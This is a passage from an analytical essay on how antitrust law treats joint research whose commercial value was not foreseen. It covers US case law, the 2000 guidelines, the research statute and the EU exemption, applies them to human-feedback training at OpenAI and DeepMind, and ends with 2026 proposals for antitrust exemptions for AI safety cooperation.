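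Antitrust law's basic test compares competition with the agreement to competition without it. The result therefore depends partly on whether the same technology would have been developed anyway, which is also what made it so hard to say how much credit safety researchers deserve for human-feedback training. If each partner would soon have developed the same thing alone, the agreement brings few benefits and may have removed a competitor.

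Courts usually judge joint research under the rule of reason because the partners actually combine something. Two companies that only promised each other not to study a subject would be in much the same position as the carburettor makers, even if they called their arrangement joint research.

### A promise between two shops

The best-known statement about timing comes from a dispute between two retailers. In 1972 Polk Bros., an appliance and furniture seller, and Forest City, a seller of building materials and tools, agreed to share a new building near Chicago. Each promised not to sell the other's main products there. Ten years later Forest City had new managers and falling profits, and it wanted to sell appliances. A trial judge held that the promise divided a market and was illegal per se.

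In *Polk Bros., Inc. v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc.* (1985), the Seventh Circuit appeals court disagreed. It distinguished a "naked" restraint, which only suppresses competition, from an "ancillary" one, which helps a larger project succeed. The promises were ancillary because the shops might never have built the store without them. The court said judges must ask whether an agreement promoted enterprise and productivity when the parties adopted it, and called what happened afterward "the wrong focus".

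Its reasoning is about incentives. An employer who hires a salesman might give him customer lists only if he promises not to compete later. Once he leaves, all that remains is a restriction on competition. A judge who looked only at that moment would strike the promise down, and employers would stop sharing their lists. Research partners have a similar problem, because each has to reveal information to the other before anyone knows what the project will produce.

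*Polk Bros.* is often useful to companies defending an old agreement, but it settles less than the quotation suggests. The date of adoption determines which test applies. If the agreement arguably promoted productivity at the start, a court must still apply the rule of reason, and the opinion doesn't say that later effects are irrelevant under that test. Its rule about ancillary restraints may also be less secure now. Sweat, in *Deslandes v. McDonald's*, argues that the rule is directly contradicted by a 2023 opinion by Judge Easterbrook, who had sat on the *Polk Bros.* panel.

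Another appeals court relied on *Polk Bros.* in *Valley Drug v. Geneva* (2003). Abbott Laboratories, which made the drug Hytrin, had paid two companies with cheaper generic versions to stay off the market for a time. A court later held one of Abbott's patents invalid. Buyers argued that Abbott had therefore never had the right to exclude competitors, so the deals simply divided the market.

The Eleventh Circuit held that the later ruling didn't make the patent irrelevant, because courts should judge whether an agreement was reasonable as of the time the parties made it. The court worried that few people would risk settling a patent dispute if a later ruling on the patent could expose them to treble damages, which let victims of US antitrust violations recover three times their losses. It left room for a different result if the owner knew all along that the patent was invalid. In *FTC v. Actavis*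 (2013), the Supreme Court took a stricter view of such payments, but it objected to how much protection the patent gave them, not to judging agreements as of the time they were made.

### The copier nobody wanted

Unlike those two cases, *SCM v. Xerox* was about research, and that research became far more valuable than most of the industry had expected.

Chester Carlson invented xerography, the process behind the modern photocopier, in the 1930s. Between 1944 and 1947, he and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation that took over his patents, approached 36 companies, but none was interested enough to pursue it. A small company later renamed Xerox began paying for research at Battelle in 1947. In 1956 the company agreed to buy the four basic patents, with exclusive rights to the rest. It delivered its first automatic plain-paper copier in 1960, and its revenue rose from $47 million to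 $1.7 billion in ten years. Xerox refused to license competitors to make plain-paper copiers.

One of those competitors, SCM, sued in 1973. The jury found that the 1956 agreement unreasonably restrained trade as of 1964 and 1969, and it put SCM's losses at $37.1 million, or $111.3 million when tripled. The trial judge refused to award damages, and the appeals court upheld his decision.

In *SCM Corporation v. Xerox Corporation* (1981), Judge Meskill looked mainly at the circumstances in which Xerox acquired the patents. There was no automatic plain-paper copier in 1956, and the market that Xerox later dominated appeared between eight and thirteen years after the agreement. The agreement therefore had no competition to restrain in 1956.

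SCM replied that Xerox had foreseen its success. The evidence was mixed. Xerox had speculated that even a non-exclusive licence was worth $70 million, but in 1958 it considered having IBM make its copiers, and IBM turned the idea down as a bad business risk. The jury had implicitly found Xerox's eventual monopoly reasonably foreseeable. Meskill accepted that a rational jury could reach that conclusion but still ruled for Xerox. He thought that awarding treble damages for what a court might consider, "with the benefit of hindsight, to be too much success", would seriously threaten the patent system.

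So in this case even a correct forecast didn't create liability. Drawing broader conclusions from it is risky because Meskill's reasoning depends on patent law, which gives inventors a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing their inventions. Companies that share secret know-how have made no such bargain with the public. Rivals that pool their research also already compete with each other, whereas Battelle wasn't even a potential competitor of Xerox.

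### Rules that look at later effects

SCM could cite a Supreme Court precedent. The chemical company du Pont had bought 23% of General Motors, and about thirty years later the government sued under the Clayton Act, which restricts acquisitions that reduce competition. In 1957 the Court held that the government could challenge such a purchase whenever it became reasonably likely to restrain trade or create a monopoly. In 1975 it added that "acquisition" includes keeping what one has bought. Meskill refused to apply this to a lawfully acquired patent, but a company that buys another kind of asset may still face a challenge later, even if the purchase was harmless at the time.

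Obligations that continue are also open to later review, so partners who must keep sharing discoveries are in a weaker legal position than partners who have finished. Battelle had promised to keep giving Xerox its future xerography patents and know-how. Meskill wrote that this promise was the only part of the agreement SCM could reasonably have challenged as of 1964 or 1969, but he didn't have to decide the point because SCM hadn't shown that those later patents harmed it.

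In a separate case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint against Xerox's monopoly in 1973, and two years later Xerox agreed to license all its patents for nominal royalties. Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, finds that the compulsory licences promoted innovation by other firms in the copier industry. Xerox owed SCM nothing for having excluded it, but could no longer keep it out. This seems sensible, because damages punish a company for something it can no longer change, while an order to license affects only what it does next. But competitors had to wait a long time for the order, which came fifteen years after the first copier.

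### The 2000 guidelines

Under the guidelines, the agencies considered both what was expected and what happened. They assessed an agreement as of the time it might harm competition, which could be when the parties formed it or much later.

In one of the guidelines' examples, 25 small and mid-sized banks set up a network of cash machines and agree not to join any other network, so that the venture will have enough business to get started. Several other networks are forming at the time. Ten years later the venture has 900 banks and 60% of the machines in the area, and customers complain that fees are rising fast. Although the wording of the ban hasn't changed, the agency would examine the effect it has now that it binds 900 banks instead of 25.

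This could be hard on companies that had invested heavily based on the original terms. When the agencies assessed a collaboration after its formation, they therefore considered the participants' reasonable expectations if the participants had made large sunk investments, which they couldn't recover, before the collaboration became anticompetitive. These expectations didn't exempt the collaboration, and the guidelines gave no formula for weighing them.

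The agencies treated a restriction as unnecessary if the partners could have achieved much the same benefits by practical and much less restrictive means. In deciding this, the agencies considered only the means available when the partners made the agreement, except in unusual circumstances. A better arrangement that somebody thought of five years later therefore didn't normally count against a research team.

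Unexpected benefits counted for little under this approach. The agencies ignored vague or speculative efficiency claims, and gave less weight to benefits that would arrive late, because those are harder to predict. A project with no foreseeable product can offer little at the start except speculative or distant benefits. Its partners could truthfully say that basic research often produces useful things, but they couldn't have shown how much this project would produce, or when. If the project also risked harm, they would have needed other benefits to justify it.

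Under the safety zone for research, the agencies didn't normally challenge a collaboration for its effects on innovation if at least three independent research efforts remained outside it. Each of the three needed the necessary assets, an incentive to do similar work, and a realistic chance of competing with the project. To judge this, the agencies looked at each effort's funding, skilled staff, timing and ability to bring results to market. Suppose six laboratories could do a certain kind of research and two join forces. The project is in the safety zone because four others remain. If two of those four later give up, the project loses the usual protection, even though its members haven't changed what they are doing.

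The agencies examined projects outside the safety zone under the ordinary rules, and falling outside it didn't make a project illegal. A second, general safety zone covered collaborations that, together with their members, held no more than 20% of each market affected. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se.

The research zone is hardest to apply to the kind of project that most needs it, because counting similar efforts requires deciding what the research is for. In 2017, a lawyer who saw human-feedback training as a way to teach robots would have counted different laboratories from one who saw it as a way to build chatbots.

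According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance* (2026), the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they no longer gave the public reliable guidance. The withdrawal removed the safety zones, which were only promises about enforcement, but didn't change the statutes or court decisions. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidelines. One proposal, from the research centre ICLE, includes a grace period for collaborations whose market share later grows past the limit.

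### The research statute and its filing

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 bars courts from treating joint research and development as illegal per se. Courts must instead judge whether it is reasonable, considering all the factors that affect competition, including effects on research markets. U.S. Congress (1993) extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

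The Act protects only what falls within its definition of a joint venture. The definition excludes exchanging information about prices, costs or marketing that the project doesn't reasonably need. With narrow exceptions, it also excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. The FTC and U.S. Department of Justice noted in 2000 that agreements to market the resulting products jointly, or to limit what members sell independently, could still be illegal per se.

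Members can also limit what they would have to pay if they lost a case. According to the FTC, a venture that has filed a voluntary written notification with the commission and the attorney general owes a successful plaintiff only actual damages, interest and reasonable attorney's fees. If the venture causes $10 million of harm, its members pay $10 million in damages instead of $30 million. For harm $H$, the filing saves

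$$3H - H = 2H$$

and the saving therefore grows with the harm. If research that looked worthless creates a valuable market, and the members unlawfully shut a competitor out of it at a cost of $200 million, the filing saves them $400 million. It is worth most when the partners have underestimated what they were working on.

The filing doesn't make unlawful conduct lawful, and it protects only conduct within the scope of what the members disclosed. A venture that files as a research project and then starts setting the terms on which its members sell the results can't rely on the original filing. The agencies also publish a notice naming the members and the venture's purpose, which some companies may not want.

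The Act requires courts to judge joint research by its reasonableness but doesn't specify whether to judge it as of the start or later. A court could follow *Polk Bros.* and begin with what the partners were trying to do, or it could emphasise how the venture has since affected competition. Either approach would fit the Act's wording.

### The European exemption

EU law is more definite about dates. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits meet certain conditions. Regulation 2023/1066, which runs from July 2023 to June 2035, exempts a category of joint research, so companies that meet its terms don't have to justify each agreement.

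Competing companies qualify for the exemption if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they sign. The limit doesn't apply at that point to companies that don't compete with each other. The exemption lasts as long as the research does and, if the partners exploit the results jointly, for another seven years after they first sell a resulting product in the EU. It can continue after that while their combined share of the market for the new product is no more than 25%, with about two years' grace if the share rises above the limit.

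If two competitors with a combined market share of 20% sign a joint research agreement in 2026 and first sell a product in early 2028, their exemption continues for seven years after that sale, until early 2035. This holds even if they have 60% of the product's market by 2031. If they first sold the product in 2030, they would get only about five of the seven years, because the regulation expires in June 2035 unless the EU extends or replaces it. Until the exemption ends, their market share at signing matters more than how well the product sells, as long as they avoid certain serious restrictions, such as banning members from doing their own research in unrelated fields.

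The European Commission or a national authority can withdraw the exemption if an agreement turns out to have effects that the treaty doesn't allow, for instance because it leaves the new product without effective competition. Withdrawal applies only from then on, so it doesn't make the earlier cooperation unlawful.

When research has no expected product, it can be unclear whether the companies doing it count as competitors. Companies are competitors here if they sell something that the research could improve or replace. If two chemical companies study a reaction that seems to have no industrial use, they may reasonably believe that they don't compete and needn't calculate a market share. If the reaction later improves a plastic that both were selling when they signed the research agreement, an outsider can argue that they were competitors from the start.

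### Unexpected value and harm to competition

An unexpectedly valuable result isn't an antitrust problem in itself. Suppose the chemical companies' discovery cuts the cost of making the plastic by a fifth. If each company is free to use it, set its own prices and continue its own research, customers will probably pay less and have as many suppliers as before. The companies' lawyers may have completely misjudged the project's commercial prospects without harming anyone.

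Any harm comes from restrictions attached to the discovery. The companies might agree to delay using it, or slow their research because neither fears that the other will get ahead. They might also have the venture charge each of them $50 a tonne to use the process and pay the profits back to them as owners. Each would then treat the $50 as a cost of producing another tonne, so prices would be higher even if the two competed hard for every customer. The 2000 guidelines warned about such inflated internal charges.

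An existing restriction can still become more harmful if the research succeeds. A promise not to license a new process to outsiders hardly matters while the process is worthless, but it can shut out a competitor once nobody can sell the plastic at a profit without that process. Suppose the two companies, which sell 30% of the plastic, made such a promise in 2026, and the process becomes essential in 2031.

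| Who decides | What matters about 2026 | What can happen in 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A US court hearing a competitor's claim for damages | Whether the promise helped the research to go ahead | Success alone shouldn't make the companies liable, but the effect of the promise might; the filing decides whether damages triple |
| US agencies, if they still followed the 2000 guidelines | Whether three similar research efforts existed elsewhere; 30% is too much for the general safety zone | They reassess the promise, allowing for money the companies had already sunk |
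| EU authorities | Whether the reaction could improve a product both companies sold; if so, 30% is over the limit and there is no exemption | If the exemption does apply, it continues unless an authority withdraws it for the future |

A mistaken forecast is not unlawful in any of these systems. The companies' expectations can still help them, most clearly under the agencies' old allowance for sunk investment. A research plan dated 2026 would be much better evidence of those expectations than an executive's memory in 2031.

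## What could lawyers for rival labs have known, and what can they know now?

Rival AI companies have already done safety research together that turned out to be very valuable commercially. When the 2017 paper on human-feedback training came out, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, while their co-authors Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at Google's DeepMind. Suppose the two companies had asked an antitrust lawyer then, and again in 2020 and 2022, whether they could continue the research together.

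The advice here is a reconstruction, not a record of what any real lawyer wrote. It relies on evidence that existed at each date, although we know some of what the researchers could have told the lawyer only from Christiano's later recollections. The federal guidelines of 2000 applied on all three dates.

### Summer 2017

The two labs hardly competed for customers, because OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell. Justice Department and FTC guidelines also covered potential competitors, such as a company that would probably enter a market if there were no agreement, but it was unclear which market that would be. The experiments suggested a market for robots, or perhaps for tools that save engineers from writing goals by hand.

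The agencies could also treat research itself as a market, but only when doing it depended on assets or characteristics that particular companies had. Research that cost about $60 in computing and labour per Atari game was unlikely to qualify. If the agencies had tried anyway, the lawyer could have pointed to at least three other groups working on similar methods, including Akrour's, Wilson's and the one at Darmstadt. University groups seldom sell products, but under the guidelines their research still counted if somebody else could bring it to market, so the project was probably inside the safety zone.

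The partners would mostly have exchanged code, experimental designs and results they meant to publish. Under the guidelines, sharing know-how could be necessary for joint research, and sharing prices, costs or business plans was a greater concern.

The lawyer would have learned the most by asking the researchers what they wanted to try next. Christiano was already trying the technique on language, so his answer would have revealed a possible product that was barely apparent from the published experiments. He would also have said that the first prototype looked weak.

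A reasonable lawyer would have advised the companies to go ahead, leave each other free to do the same research alone, and file the voluntary notification that limits damages. The lawyer should also have asked the researchers to report back as soon as the method worked on language.

### Autumn 2020

By September 2020 the method worked well on summaries, and "Learning to summarize from human feedback" listed dialogue, translation and question answering as further uses. OpenAI had begun offering GPT-3 to developers that summer, and Google already ran a search engine and a translation service, so the two companies were at least potential competitors.

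Under the guidelines, joint research was more worrying when a partner already had a secure hold on a market and the new work might take sales from its existing product. A system that answers questions directly could take business from a search engine, and in October the Justice Department sued Google for monopolising search. The lawyer would have had to ask whether Google might prefer the joint project to go slowly.

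Counting independent research efforts had also become harder. The groups at Darmstadt and MIT had trained language systems on human feedback, but with much smaller models. Facebook, Nvidia and Microsoft had larger language models than those OpenAI used for its summaries, but Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Under the guidelines, others could count if they had the assets and the incentive to do similar research, even if they hadn't started. On a generous count there were about three, and if one lost interest there would be too few.

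The paper made clear how much the results depended on training the contractors well, so a joint team would have shared that know-how as well as code. Each partner might also have feared that the other would hold back its best ideas, learn what it could and leave. In one of the guidelines' examples, two software companies address this fear by agreeing not to do similar research outside their venture. The agencies would have looked for less restrictive solutions, such as specifying what each company must contribute or requiring both to share all relevant research. The lawyer should have preferred these too, since the joint-research statute mostly doesn't protect bans on outside research.

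In 2020, lawyers would have advised the labs to continue, but to keep sales and product staff out of the project, exchange no information about prices or release plans, and review the project again within six months.

### Early 2022

Once OpenAI had made InstructGPT its default model, the lawyer no longer had to predict whether the research would lead to a product. Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, so the partners were developing competing models of the same kind.

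Anthropic was the only obvious independent effort to train a general assistant with human feedback. Counting teams that taught models to follow instructions by supervised fine-tuning would have raised the number, but OpenAI's results suggested that some of those methods were weak substitutes. The general safety zone, with its limit of 20% of the market, probably wouldn't have helped either, because few companies sold access to large language models.

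The information the partners exchanged would have mattered most. OpenAI had published combined figures on its customers' requests, which the guidelines treated as less worrying than data about individual companies. Google would have learned much more from the customers' actual prompts or an account of which training runs had failed.

A careful lawyer would probably have split the project. The companies could have shared tests for harmful behaviour, while each trained its own assistant.

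| Date | What to ask the researchers | What they could have answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | What will you try next? | Language, though the first prototype looked weak |
| 2020 | Is anyone moving this into a product? | Some of Christiano's colleagues were starting to |
| 2022 | What would each company do without the other? | Train its own assistant, as OpenAI already had |

The method's commercial value could have helped the partners defend working together, because the guidelines counted better products and earlier releases as benefits of collaboration. If OpenAI and DeepMind had needed each other to develop the method in 2017, they could have cited its later success in their favour. By 2022 that argument was weak, because OpenAI had shown it could finish the work alone.

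### What the companies have done since 2025

Recent cooperation has been narrower. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for unsafe behaviour. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they used only publicly released models, and suggests that they may have feared regulators. That is a guess, and it is equally plausible that they wanted to protect trade secrets.

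The companies also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Few details of how this works are public, according to Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). ICLE cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the forum to help detect "adversarial distillation", or copying a model by training another on its outputs. The companies were reportedly unsure how much they could lawfully share. Detecting such copying may keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, but it also has commercial value because it protects the companies from cheap imitations like Vicuna.

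On 12 September 2026 Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow development of the most advanced models until safety research catches up. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. According to NDTV Profit, he saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google didn't comment.

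The law firm Holland & Knight describes Amodei's plan as having three steps. The first puts independent evaluators inside each company, which a company can do without talking to its rivals. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on development, which Amodei wrote might require government mediation or antitrust waivers. The third extends coordination to other countries.

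### Exemption, guidance or neither

Agreeing to slow down is legally far riskier than agreeing to test models. In one example from the 2000 guidelines, three makers of torch batteries can each produce a battery that lasts a hundred years. They expect to earn less if all three sell it, so they agree to keep using a part that prevents batteries from lasting that long. The agencies would probably have called this illegal per se. AI companies that agreed to hold back a more capable model would have a better motive, but Holland & Knight doubts that any safety reason would save an agreement that a court saw as purely a limit on output. The firm thinks a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different.

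Current and former officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, because regulation combined with an exemption could keep out new competitors, which he called "moat digging". Mondaq quotes three others. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing law deals with dangerous products and contains no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under the previous administration, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

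Kanter's argument works well for joint tests and warnings about threats, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point about limits on development, which the law may well prohibit. Part of the disagreement comes from people using "safety cooperation" for both kinds of cooperation.

It is also unclear how broad an antitrust exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow, and reports that some smaller companies fear it would strengthen the largest ones. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) says that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request "a ruse".

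A more limited bill before Congress, from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Reports differ on whether it is in the annual defence bill. NDTV Profit cites one unnamed person who says it is. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before negotiations. The word "sought" in her headline suggests that the exemption may not have survived the negotiations.

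New guidance could arrive sooner than a statute. On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into replacing the 2000 guidelines, asking about data sharing and new technologies, among other things. TechFreedom (2026) criticised the old safety zone for research as narrow and static, which is fair because the number of independent efforts would have changed quickly between 2017 and 2022. ITIF thinks mistaken objections to joint research are especially dangerous because innovation drives long-run growth. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said the revision was still under way in July, and the agencies had apparently published no draft by early October. Woodward has since pointed to a possible model, a 2014 statement on cybersecurity that reassured companies they could exchange technical warnings and defences, as opposed to prices or business plans.

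In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts mostly opposed an exemption and welcomed guidance. One preferred guidance because agencies can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can amend a law. The same expert warned that a Supreme Court decision may prevent courts from letting safety benefits make up for lost competition. If so, a joint project that also improves products is easier to defend than one that only makes them safer, unless customers value the safety. Agency guidance also can't stop states or private companies from suing.

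### Who has to predict what?

Felstead makes several proposals. Congress could extend the joint-research statute to cover temporary pauses after a company discovers a specific danger, with a time limit and a public review process. It could also exempt exchanges of safety information, as a 2015 law does for cybersecurity. The agencies could include a safe harbour for AI safety research in new guidelines, or companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it gives its view of a particular plan.

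These proposals don't all require somebody to know in advance which research is safety research.

| Proposal | What somebody has to identify | Need to predict what research will produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing each other's models | A model that already exists | Little |
| The Banks–Schiff bill, or an exemption like the one for cybersecurity | Information about a listed threat | Little, if read narrowly |
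| A safe harbour for AI safety research | Research that counts as safety work | High |
| An exception for pauses | A danger that justifies stopping | Little, but somebody must judge the danger |
| A business review | The details of one project | Moderate, and only for that project |
| General guidelines like those of 2000 | Likely products and similar research elsewhere | High, but with no need for a safety label |

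A safe harbour for safety research is the riskiest of these if it depends on the work's purpose. The 2017 paper would have qualified easily because it began with the problem of machines that pursue the wrong goal. If the protection had no end date, it would still have covered the partners in 2022, when they were developing competing assistants. Felstead's longer paper lists exchanging alignment methods as one useful form of cooperation, and human-feedback training is such a method.

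The Banks–Schiff bill could run into the same problem, depending on how broadly a court reads information "related to" loss of control. A report that a model tried to escape its test environment clearly qualifies. A better way of training models to obey might qualify too, and it could become a capability advance, as human-feedback training did. Limiting the bill to incidents, warning signs and defences against them would avoid most of this problem, but it would also leave out research that might prevent the incidents.

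### Approve once, or keep checking?

A lawyer can approve a joint project once, at the start, or review it again later. A single approval takes less work and gives both partners something to rely on when they invest. But the lawyer has to give it when the least is known, and the 2017 advice would have been badly out of date by 2022. A lawyer who gets only one chance also has more reason to refuse anything that might have commercial value. Even with approval, the partners have less certainty than it seems, because US authorities can examine years later how a continuing duty to share discoveries works.

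For a rough comparison from the history of human-feedback training, suppose the project began in June 2017 and the lawyers' advice had to change when the September 2020 results came out.

| When the lawyer checks again | Checks before September 2020 | First check after the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | None |
| Every June | 3 | Nine months later |
| Every June and December | 6 | Three months later |
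| When people prefer the system's work to human work on a task that customers might pay for | 1 | Immediately |

OpenAI first put a version of InstructGPT into use in January 2021. The yearly check would have come five months later, and the twice-yearly check just before. A check prompted by results does best here, partly because anyone designing it now has hindsight. Results would also have prompted a check in September 2019, when people preferred the copied Reddit summaries to human ones, and that false alarm would have taken up a few meetings. More seriously, the same rule could have missed AI-feedback training, whose main advantage was cheaper labels. Partners therefore need several triggers, including a large fall in cost and any use in a product, as well as fixed dates in case nobody reports a trigger.

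How often to check depends on how fast the field moves. Suppose each check costs $c$, important changes arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, and every month in which one goes unnoticed costs $h$. With a check every $T$ months, a change waits $T/2$ months on average, so the yearly cost is

$$\frac{12c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

which is lowest when $T = \sqrt{24c/(\lambda h)}$. If a check costs $50,000, a missed month costs $100,000 and there is one important change every two years, the best interval is about five months. With two changes a year, it falls to about two and a half. These figures are invented, and the harm is hard to price, but the formula shows why a schedule that suits chemicals may be too slow for AI. ICLE's proposed grace period of two years for successful collaborations has this weakness. A grace period that began when InstructGPT became the default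 would have lasted until January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

Repeated checks carry risks as well as legal fees. A partner that has learned what it wanted could use a check as an excuse to leave, and companies that expect this will share less from the start. The agreement can reduce this risk by letting both partners keep using whatever they have already developed together. Researchers may also play down results to avoid setting off a trigger. Each check also produces documents about the project's commercial prospects, which a competitor's lawyers might later use to argue that the partners foresaw the harm.

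The check can leak information, since both companies must describe their product plans. An independent lawyer could hear each company separately and tell them only what they may continue to exchange. The 2000 guidelines suggested third parties for similar purposes.

Once an engineer learns how a rival got its training runs to work, a later check cannot undo that. Companies starting a joint project could therefore share finished results and tests first, and let their engineers meet only after they have checked what the method is likely to be used for.
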